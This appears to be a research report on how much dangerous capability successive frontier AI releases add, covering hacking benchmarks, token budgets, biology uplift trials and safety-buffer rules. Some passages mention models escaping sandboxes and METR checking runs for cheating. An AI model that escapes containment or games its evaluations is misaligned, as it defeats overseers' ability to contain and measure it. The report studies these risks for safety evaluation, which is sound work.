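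According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, including many that matter most for dangerous autonomy.

AISI used its hacking tests to estimate time horizons at an 80% success rate. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14, or 2.8 doublings, without any further training. The estimates given earlier for a fourfold step in effective compute ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 doublings. Those estimates used different tasks and a 50% success rate, but they suggest that a twentyfold increase in the token budget can lengthen the horizon as much as one to three fourfold steps in effective compute.

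### The gap between two models depends on the budget

A larger token budget helps newer models more than older ones. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the trend in the best time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a newer model's horizon is twice as long as an older one's on the low-budget trend, it is about three times as long on the high-budget trend (2^1.6 ≈ 3.0).

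McFadyen and colleagues examined where such differences come from and found that, on the hacking challenges, newer models solved harder tasks, succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens. A low token limit can hide newer models' ability to solve harder tasks, because those tasks often need more tokens. But AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set.

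A developer could therefore test two models under the same limit and still underestimate the capability gain between them. Anthropic's 2023 plan to spend up to about $1,000 on computing for each attempt was thorough for its time, but a fixed limit may miss more as models get better at using larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at equal budgets over a wide range. The results would then cover both what almost anyone could do with a model and what a well-funded attacker could do.

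Even very large budgets do not help with every task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, found that extra spending raised scores on Cybench, a hacking test, but not on a defensive test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the defensive test and cost less than some models that scored lower. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, across ten leading models, longer attempts stopped helping after a point, and models that made several attempts often failed to identify the right one.

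Hackers can run an attack and see right away whether it works, and AISI's hacking tests likewise told models when they had succeeded. A plan for growing a pathogen can't be checked that quickly, and AISI suggests that gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. The same increase in budget could therefore improve hacking ability a great deal and biological ability only a little, and a single figure for effective compute would not show the difference.

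### How much comes from longer thinking

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that longer thinking accounts for most of the gains from reasoning training. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its answers and read off what it would have scored at the older model's length. He attributed any improvement at that length to better reasoning and the rest to longer thinking.

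| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Harder competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A developer that held both models to the same length would have recorded only 6 of the 34 points gained on the first test. That choice would have affected the measured size of the step, and therefore whether the step called for new safety tests.

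Two researchers at Epoch AI had already studied the same models and attributed about half the gain to longer thinking. They tested the reasoning model with its thinking switched off, but its answers were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord corrected for this difference in length. His result comes from one pair of models from one company, and he notes that the split between reasoning training and longer thinking could change as developers do more reinforcement learning.

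In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates that developers typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute. He concludes that most future gains from this approach will require ever longer reasoning, which users pay for each time they run the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reasoning models improve largely by using longer outputs, but disputes how long the added costs last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. It also calls the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because Ord read the slopes from an OpenAI chart without numbers on one axis, and because better training methods can make the slope much steeper. Reinforcement learning has also let models do tasks they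 could not do before with any amount of test-time compute.

Falling costs help customers, but they also shorten the time a safety test stays useful. If a dangerous ability appears only at 20 times the tested budget, and costs fall fivefold to tenfold a year, the original budget would be enough to reach it in 16 to 22 months. Part of that fall comes from newer and smaller models, which need their own tests.

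Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection. If an agent completes a task twice as long for twice the cost, it is doing more work, as a person would, and its cost relative to human labour has not changed. Redwood Research would attribute a gain to longer thinking only if the agent's cost rose as a share of the human cost. It suspects that most progress in 2025 came from completing larger tasks, though it illustrated the argument with invented data. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to human working time, which fits this view.

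The dispute matters more for the economics of AI than for test budgets, since a low budget hides how well a model does on the longest tasks in either case. It affects who can produce the next increase in ability. Only someone who can train the model can add reinforcement learning, but any customer with enough money can buy more thinking time after the developer has finished testing.

### What it costs to count these gains

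Defenders of effective compute can point out that Anthropic's 2024–25 definition relied on test scores, which would reflect a large gain from reasoning training even if training compute hardly changed. But the definition left out post-training, so a developer would have to extend it to finished models and decide how long to let them think.

Anthropic meant its calendar rule to catch such gains. The original three-month period would have required a round of tests in the four months between o1 and o3, but the later six-month period might not have. Large gains can also occur within three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on hacking challenges between August and November 2025. Anthropic's later wording referred to six months' worth of improvements, so a developer could count an unusually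 fast quarter as more than three months' worth, but only if it could measure post-training progress.

Measuring finished models on risk-related tests would close much of this gap, but effective compute would no longer help developers plan tests in advance. A developer can predict weeks ahead when a pretraining run will reach four times the compute of the last one, and can book staff and outside testers for that date. If a fourfold step were instead defined as a certain rise in test scores, the developer would learn that it had taken the step only after running the tests. Quick automated tests could still show when to begin slower ones, such as trials with human participants, but the developer could use those scores directly, without converting them into effective compute.

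The safety buffer changes in the same way. Sixfold growth in pretraining compute takes time and money that a developer can estimate. An equivalent rise in scores might take a year of larger training runs or a few weeks of reinforcement learning, and a customer might achieve part of it by paying for more tokens. Testers would need to predict how scores will respond to more training and larger budgets to restore some advance warning. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs, but lists whether this can work as an open question.

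## Hacking ability from one release to the next

Hacking is easier to score than most dangerous abilities, and Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI have run the same hacking tests on several successive models. The results give some idea of how much ability a single release can add.

Attackers need two skills, which have improved at different speeds. Discovery means finding a flaw in software. Exploitation means using a flaw to do something the owner has not allowed, such as running the attacker's own code.

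### Successive models on the same tests

CyberGym gives a model general descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software and tests whether it can trigger each one. Most of the CyberGym scores below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The score for Opus 4.5 comes from *Section 3*, a web summary of the card's charts.

ExploitGym is harder because the model has to go on to run unauthorised code. It covers 898 flaws that developers have since repaired. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores. CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, requires complete attacks. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), gives its scores. The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

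| Step | Releases | Months apart | Test | Result | Attempts or budget | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 → Opus 4.1 | May → August 2025 | 2.5 | Anthropic's hacking challenges | 16 → 18 of 35 | At least one success in 30 attempts | Less than fourfold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | November 2025 → February 2026 | 2.5 | CyberGym | 51% → 67% | One attempt | – |
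| Claude Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | February → April 2026 | 2 | CyberGym | 67% → 83% | One attempt | No public figure |
| The same | | | ExploitGym | 15 → 157 of 898 | Two hours per task | |
| The same | | | The Last Ones, average steps | 16 → 22 of 32 | 100 million tokens | |
| Claude Mythos Preview → Mythos 5 | April → June 2026 | 2 | CyScenarioBench | 29.2% → 36.7% | One attempt | – |
| o1 → o3 | December 2024 → April 2025 | 4 | OpenAI's professional-level challenges | 13% → 59% | At least one success in 12 attempts | – |
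| OpenAI's models | August → November 2025 | 3 | OpenAI's hacking challenges | 27% → 76% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | March → April 2026 | 1–2 | The Last Ones, complete attacks | 0 → 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens | – |

Gains between releases two or three months apart ranged from two more solved challenges to ten times as many working exploits. Opus 4.1 had the smallest gain in the table, and it is the only model here for which Anthropic put a limit on the growth in effective compute. This fits the developers' premise that small increases in effective compute bring small gains in ability, but one pair of models is little evidence.

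Mythos Preview stands out only on the exploitation tests. On CyberGym, the step to Mythos Preview looks much like the one before it. Both steps added 16 percentage points, and the odds of success rose 1.9-fold in the first and 2.4-fold in the second. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, calls Opus 4.6 a notable jump.

OpenAI's results form two separate series. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used one version of its hacking challenges up to o3 and a rebuilt version from GPT-5 onwards. Joining the two would make OpenAI's models appear to get worse, with scores falling from 59% to 27% in four months.

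The measured gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is based on ten attempts by each model. GPT-5.5 made all three of the complete attacks, but if the two models were equally good, this would still happen by chance about one time in ten.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. No earlier Gemini model could have scored lower, so the test cannot measure any improvement in Gemini 3 Pro. It also cannot show how close the model was to its first success, which a developer needs to know to decide how long to wait before testing the next model.

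Mythos 5's gain on CyScenarioBench depends on which model it is compared with. It scored 7.5 percentage points higher than Mythos Preview and 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16.6%. Anthropic restricted access to the Mythos models and sold the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse.

Later Claude models continued to improve at hacking. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 met or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal hacking tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the November upgrade to Mythos 5.2, also released publicly as Fable 5.2, made the model better at finding flaws. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8 at identifying flaws but "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting them.

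### What Anthropic measured in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mostly to help them find and fix flaws in important software. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

The most quoted comparison uses flaws that Opus 4.6 found in version 147 of the Firefox browser and Mozilla fixed in the next version. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

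Anthropic's system card describes the test as 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes, on a part of the browser running without some of its usual protections. The counts therefore imply that Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 72% of attempts and at least partly in 84%. *Firefox 147*, another page of the web summary, also reports 84% for Mythos Preview, and 15.2% for Opus 4.6. Finished exploits alone suggest a gain of about ninetyfold, but including partial successes reduces it to 5.5-fold, because Opus 4.6 succeeded partly much more often than fully.

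Almost all the successful attempts relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without them, Mythos Preview still achieved at least partial success in 85.2% of attempts, but its rate of full success dropped from 72% to 4.4%. Opus 4.6 had almost no full successes in this version. The original result still matters because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. But it mostly measures whether a model could exploit two particular flaws, and is much weaker evidence of its ability to exploit flaws in general.

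ExploitGym offers broader evidence because it tests models on security flaws from many programs, including the Linux operating system. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of these flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The totals rise to 226 and 36 if they include attempts that exploited a different flaw from the intended one. These runs had the main security protections switched off.

ExploitBench tests models with the standard protections on. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for reaching intermediate stages. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached the highest stage, running any code it chose, on 21 flaws. No other model reached that stage on any flaw with the benchmark's own software. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the university researchers who built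 ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts.

The gap was smaller on a test of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Across 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2026, Mythos Preview stole $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model.

Discovery also improved less than exploitation in Anthropic's tests. The company ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. Mythos Preview also reached the highest level, complete control of the program, ten times, while the other two models never did.

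Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that the skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer could not have predicted the jump from what it had trained the model to do.

### AISI's results and a later version of the same model

AISI, which had no part in building the model, also measured a large gain. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at AISI's expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

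On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Complete attacks appeared suddenly, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model, to 22 for Mythos Preview. A tester who recorded every step would have seen that Opus 4.6 could already get halfway through the network.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that the previous version had never completed, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first completions of Cooling Tower also suggest improvement. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two tests. AISI concluded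 that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases", so comparing releases by name can miss some of them.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

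Only six of AISI's tasks took a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could not work out the longest task the model could handle.

### Epoch AI's review

In June 2026, Epoch AI asked whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, using a method similar to the one for its general index, and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

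Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, which most of the benchmarks measure.

It found two reasons the models had seemed equal. Some outside tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

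Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, shows that saturation can completely hide a capability gain. Mythos Preview solved every challenge Anthropic tried, but according to *Section 3*, so did Opus 4.6, even though the two models differed tenfold on ExploitGym. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the seven-month estimate, and much of the measured jump came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and the smart-contract test.

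Epoch AI reached a more cautious conclusion about discovering flaws. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just after Project Glasswing began. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though this may be easier than finding them unaided.

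Anthropic's crash test partly avoids the problem of unequal spending, since each model got one run per entry point. It suggests a real gain in discovery, with about twice as many minor crashes found. Epoch AI thought the main practical advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, both of which save human time.

### How much of the jump was better elicitation

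A developer can report a jump in hacking ability because it has become better at using its models, even if the models are no more capable. Anthropic reduced this risk when it searched for unknown flaws with Mythos Preview by running the model in the same simple software as in earlier searches. AISI likewise uses a fixed token limit and a simple set-up to measure its long-term trend.

The problem occurs with CyberGym scores. Anthropic's April system card gives Opus 4.6 a score of 67%. Epoch AI uses 74%, following a note in the later system card for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6's release had not changed, but the higher score narrows its gap to Mythos Preview from 16 points to nine, unless a similar revision would also raise Mythos Preview's score.

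On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was the only model to get full control on any flaw with the standard software. Another developer's model got full control on two flaws with proprietary software built around it, so better elicitation can produce a first success where a test had recorded none. But two is far fewer than 21, and the difference in set-up would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole gap, especially as Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark itself.

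### From exploit scores to harm

The simulated networks are easier targets than most real ones. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

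Anthropic's system card summarises results from other outside testers, who tried an early version. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running software safely.

Better exploits also help defenders, who can use them to confirm that flaws are real and decide which to repair first. The harm they cause depends partly on how fast software owners install repairs. Epoch AI expected that if a model like Mythos Preview were available to everyone, owners would need to install repairs much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

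According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. This bears more directly on danger than any benchmark score, because thresholds for misuse are mostly about what a model lets unskilled people do. However, it is an anecdote about the company's own staff, and nobody compared them with similar people using Opus 4.6.

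### Whether the step fits a sixfold buffer

Judging whether the step to Mythos Preview would fit inside a sixfold buffer requires knowing how much its hacking ability rose and how much its effective compute grew. Public tests give a rough idea of the rise in hacking ability, but no public figure establishes the growth in effective compute.

If Opus 4.6 was on Epoch AI's trend, Mythos Preview represented about nine months of normal progress in exploitation, because it came two months later and was seven months ahead of the trend. At the earlier estimates of effective-compute growth, eightfold to 50-fold a year, nine months corresponds to about fivefold to 19-fold growth. Most of that range is above a sixfold buffer. Epoch AI's confidence interval widens the range to between 2.4-fold and about 130-fold, so the step could also fit easily within the buffer.

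Estimates from single benchmarks differ even more. With the S-curve formula and an assumed slope of 5, the rise on CyberGym corresponds to 2.8-fold growth in effective compute and the rise on ExploitGym to about 20-fold. The ExploitGym result would fit within sixfold growth only if the test's slope were at least 8.4, and nobody has published a slope for it on this scale.

These conversions give the amount of effective compute that would normally produce such a gain, not the amount Anthropic used. If its effective compute grew fivefold to 19-fold, the fourfold rule would have required one or two rounds of tests before training ended, so the size of the jump doesn't count against the rule. If it grew less than fourfold, the rule would have required no test during training, and the model could have used up the whole buffer before anyone tested it.

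Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos did not break the trend once you account for its larger size and the time that had passed. A compute-based rule can easily capture growth in size. Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to specific advances by its human researchers, whose details it kept secret. Its 2024–25 definition of effective compute would count those advances only if they improved pretraining.

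Release dates are a poor guide to when a test could have given warning. Anthropic was widely using an early version of Mythos Preview internally by 24 February, six weeks before it announced the model and in the same month it released Opus 4.6.

A timely warning would have required a suitable test. Opus 4.6 had saturated Cybench and almost never produced a finished exploit, so neither result would have shown how close the next model was to producing exploits reliably. Its partial successes in Firefox and its reaching the halfway point of AISI's network were better signals. But Anthropic turned the Firefox flaws into a formal test only after Opus 4.6 had found them. Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared over the following month.

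## Biology and autonomous work from one release to the next

A release can add a lot of hacking ability and very little ability in biology. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long hacking scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the same two models, the score on a test of practical virology rose only from about 54% to 58%. An effective-compute interval that suits one of these abilities may be too long for the other.

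### Virology scores, release by release

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped build the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's 322 questions are mostly about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and many include an image. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no false ones. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities.

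OpenAI's o3 scored 44% in 2025. The 2026 scores for OpenAI's models come from tests that SecureBio ran before each release, including those reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* gives the score for Claude Opus 4.5. The other Claude scores come from *RSP Evaluations*, another page of the web summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

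| Model | Release | Score | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 44% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52% | 8 points, with several releases between |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | About 54% | 2 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About 58% | 4 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48% | None |
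| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57% | 9 points |

Mythos Preview made the largest gain of any release over the one before it. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.4 times those of Opus 4.6, but it produced ten times as many working exploits on ExploitGym.

How much a release improves in biology depends on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only two points in virology but, according to SecureBio, about nine on a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-6.2 Astra improved in virology but scored lower on specialist knowledge and molecular biology. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no distinct step up in biological ability.

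GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on the specialist test would be 15 points instead of nine if measured from a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 53%. Refusals also make some of SecureBio's scores hard to compare, because those scores leave out the questions a model declined to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a test on human pathogens, so its high score on the rest is weak evidence of how it would do on the whole test.

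### Why high scores settle little

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers for Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that models had rapidly saturated most of the public benchmarks. Models were mostly below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, for example, o1 scored about 87% and experts 60%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

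Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such a test is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. The questions leave out manual skill, access to a laboratory and real-world trial and error. Some are also artificial. In one benchmark, models must find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols, although an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg consider the virology test more informative because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing.

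Even that test had stopped working as a warning by February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the experts' average, which Anthropic had set as its warning line. The test can still rank newer models, but nobody has established what score above the line would indicate danger. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year. At the growth rates estimated earlier, effective compute goes through one and a half to three fourfold increases in a year.

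Tests that require a model to do work on a computer have the same problem. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks that combine biology with programming, and every agent tested did better than the median expert on all three.

### Trials with and without a model

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring the danger because it tests how much better people do with a model than with the internet alone. By July 2025, only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

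*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two early trials from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts. Neither found a significant benefit. The table shows a small laboratory pilot from 2024 and later trials, including two large studies, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

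| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory work | No evidence of a benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan, up to two days | 25% with the internet, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer, up to 13 hours | 4.2 times as accurate with models (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9) |
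| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |

The results differ more by type of task than by date. Models helped a great deal with written and computer-based work but had no clear effect in the laboratory, even though Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both used models from about mid-2025.

Hong and colleagues gave half their participants access to leading models from three companies, with the companies' safety filters off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the process of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the central three tasks, as did five of the 76 without. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.5-fold benefit that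 Anthropic measured for Opus 4 in written planning.

People who had the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis suggested about a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers ran it after seeing that few people had finished.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice on steps that needed no manual skill. This was another cause of the result, which some commentators took as proof that hands-on skill protects against misuse. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The trial may therefore understate how much a later model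 would help novices, and nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of that size using one.

In the Mythos Preview planning trial that *RSP Evaluations* summarises, average scores ranged from 0.27 without a model to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. The ratio is again about 2.5, but the tasks were different, so this doesn't mean progress had stopped since Opus 4. Within the trial, plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, a moderate improvement for users over one release.

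Smaller developers have even less evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing help from Reflection's model with help from a competitor's. The trial involved few participants and no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic became the first developer covered here to act on a biological threshold. The case tests whether a safety buffer gives clear warning before a model becomes dangerous.

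Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February with level 2 protections because it judged the model far enough below the weapons threshold. But the model had done somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to be near or past the threshold soon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company then decided to give its next most advanced model level 3 protections whether or not tests showed a need. It wanted the protections ready in time and expected to need practice running them.

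Anthropic tested two new models in May, the larger Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The first row of the table comes from the planning trial.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit over the internet alone | 1.53-fold | 1.70-fold | 2.53-fold | Acceptable up to 2.8-fold, significant extra risk from 5-fold |
| First long virology task | – | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.50 safe, above 0.80 over the line |
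| Second long virology task | – | 0.64 | 0.72 | The same |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Opus 4 exceeded the threshold on one long task, fell between the limits on the other, stayed within the acceptable range in the planning trial, and did no better than its predecessor on weapons knowledge. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models for three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

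The planning result is less reassuring than it looks. The internet-only group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If it had averaged 22.5%, the benefit from Opus 4 would have been exactly 2.8-fold. A revised marking scheme also lowered the benefit measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from about 2.1-fold to 1.53-fold, a larger change than the step from that model to Sonnet 4. Ho and Berg also pointed out that five times a score of 25% is 125%, so if the scale ends at 100%, no model could have reached the fivefold upper limit.

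Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold but could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached it. It released Opus 4 with level 3 protections, which included separate models that screen conversations for help with biological weapons, rewards for outsiders who found ways around the screening, and tighter controls on access to the weights. Anthropic called this a precaution and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

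Anthropic did get notice one release ahead and used it well, but that notice was a judgement about the general direction of progress. No test had shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within a sixfold increase in effective compute of the threshold. In three months, Anthropic went from judging its latest model "sufficiently far below" the threshold to being unable to say whether the next one had reached it. At average growth rates of eightfold to 50-fold a year, effective compute rises only 1.7-fold to 2.7-fold in that time, which is less than one interval. The real increase may have been larger, since Opus 4 was a bigger model than its predecessor.

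Anthropic therefore became uncertain about its models' status before any test gave a clear answer. It wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach the thresholds, which is a serious difficulty for a scheme that leaves a 1.5-fold margin for testing. The best available evidence, a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, took even longer. They began the trial a month after the release of Opus 4 and published the results in February 2026, when Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6.

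That trial is some evidence that Opus 4 did not need the stronger protections, but it was too small to settle the question. Ho and Berg thought the decision to use them was largely justified because the tests were so inconclusive. If Anthropic had waited for proof of danger, it would have sold the model for at least nine months without level 3 protections. For the buffer, this means that a developer has to act once its tests can no longer show that a model is safe, which may be well before they can show that it is dangerous.

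### Time horizons of successive models

METR's time horizon measures models' autonomous work on a common scale. To estimate it, METR runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and several people check suspicious successes for cheating. Each estimate takes at least a week or two.

Zeroshot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* reports the o3 estimate below and the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later remeasured Opus 4.5 on a larger set of tasks.

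| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 30 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger task set | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

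The horizon grew 1.5-fold from o3 to GPT-5 and 2.1-fold from GPT-5 to the first estimate for Opus 4.5, each in about four months. These gains are 0.6 and 1.1 doublings. By the estimates given earlier, each matches roughly one fourfold increase in effective compute or less. So autonomous work on software advanced at a fairly even pace during 2025, with no jump like the one in exploitation.

The lower limit of the interval for the first Opus 4.5 estimate is shorter than GPT-5's horizon, so on that evidence alone the newer model might not have improved. The estimates also depend on the method of analysis. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is a third of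 a doubling, or about half the measured gain from o3 to GPT-5.

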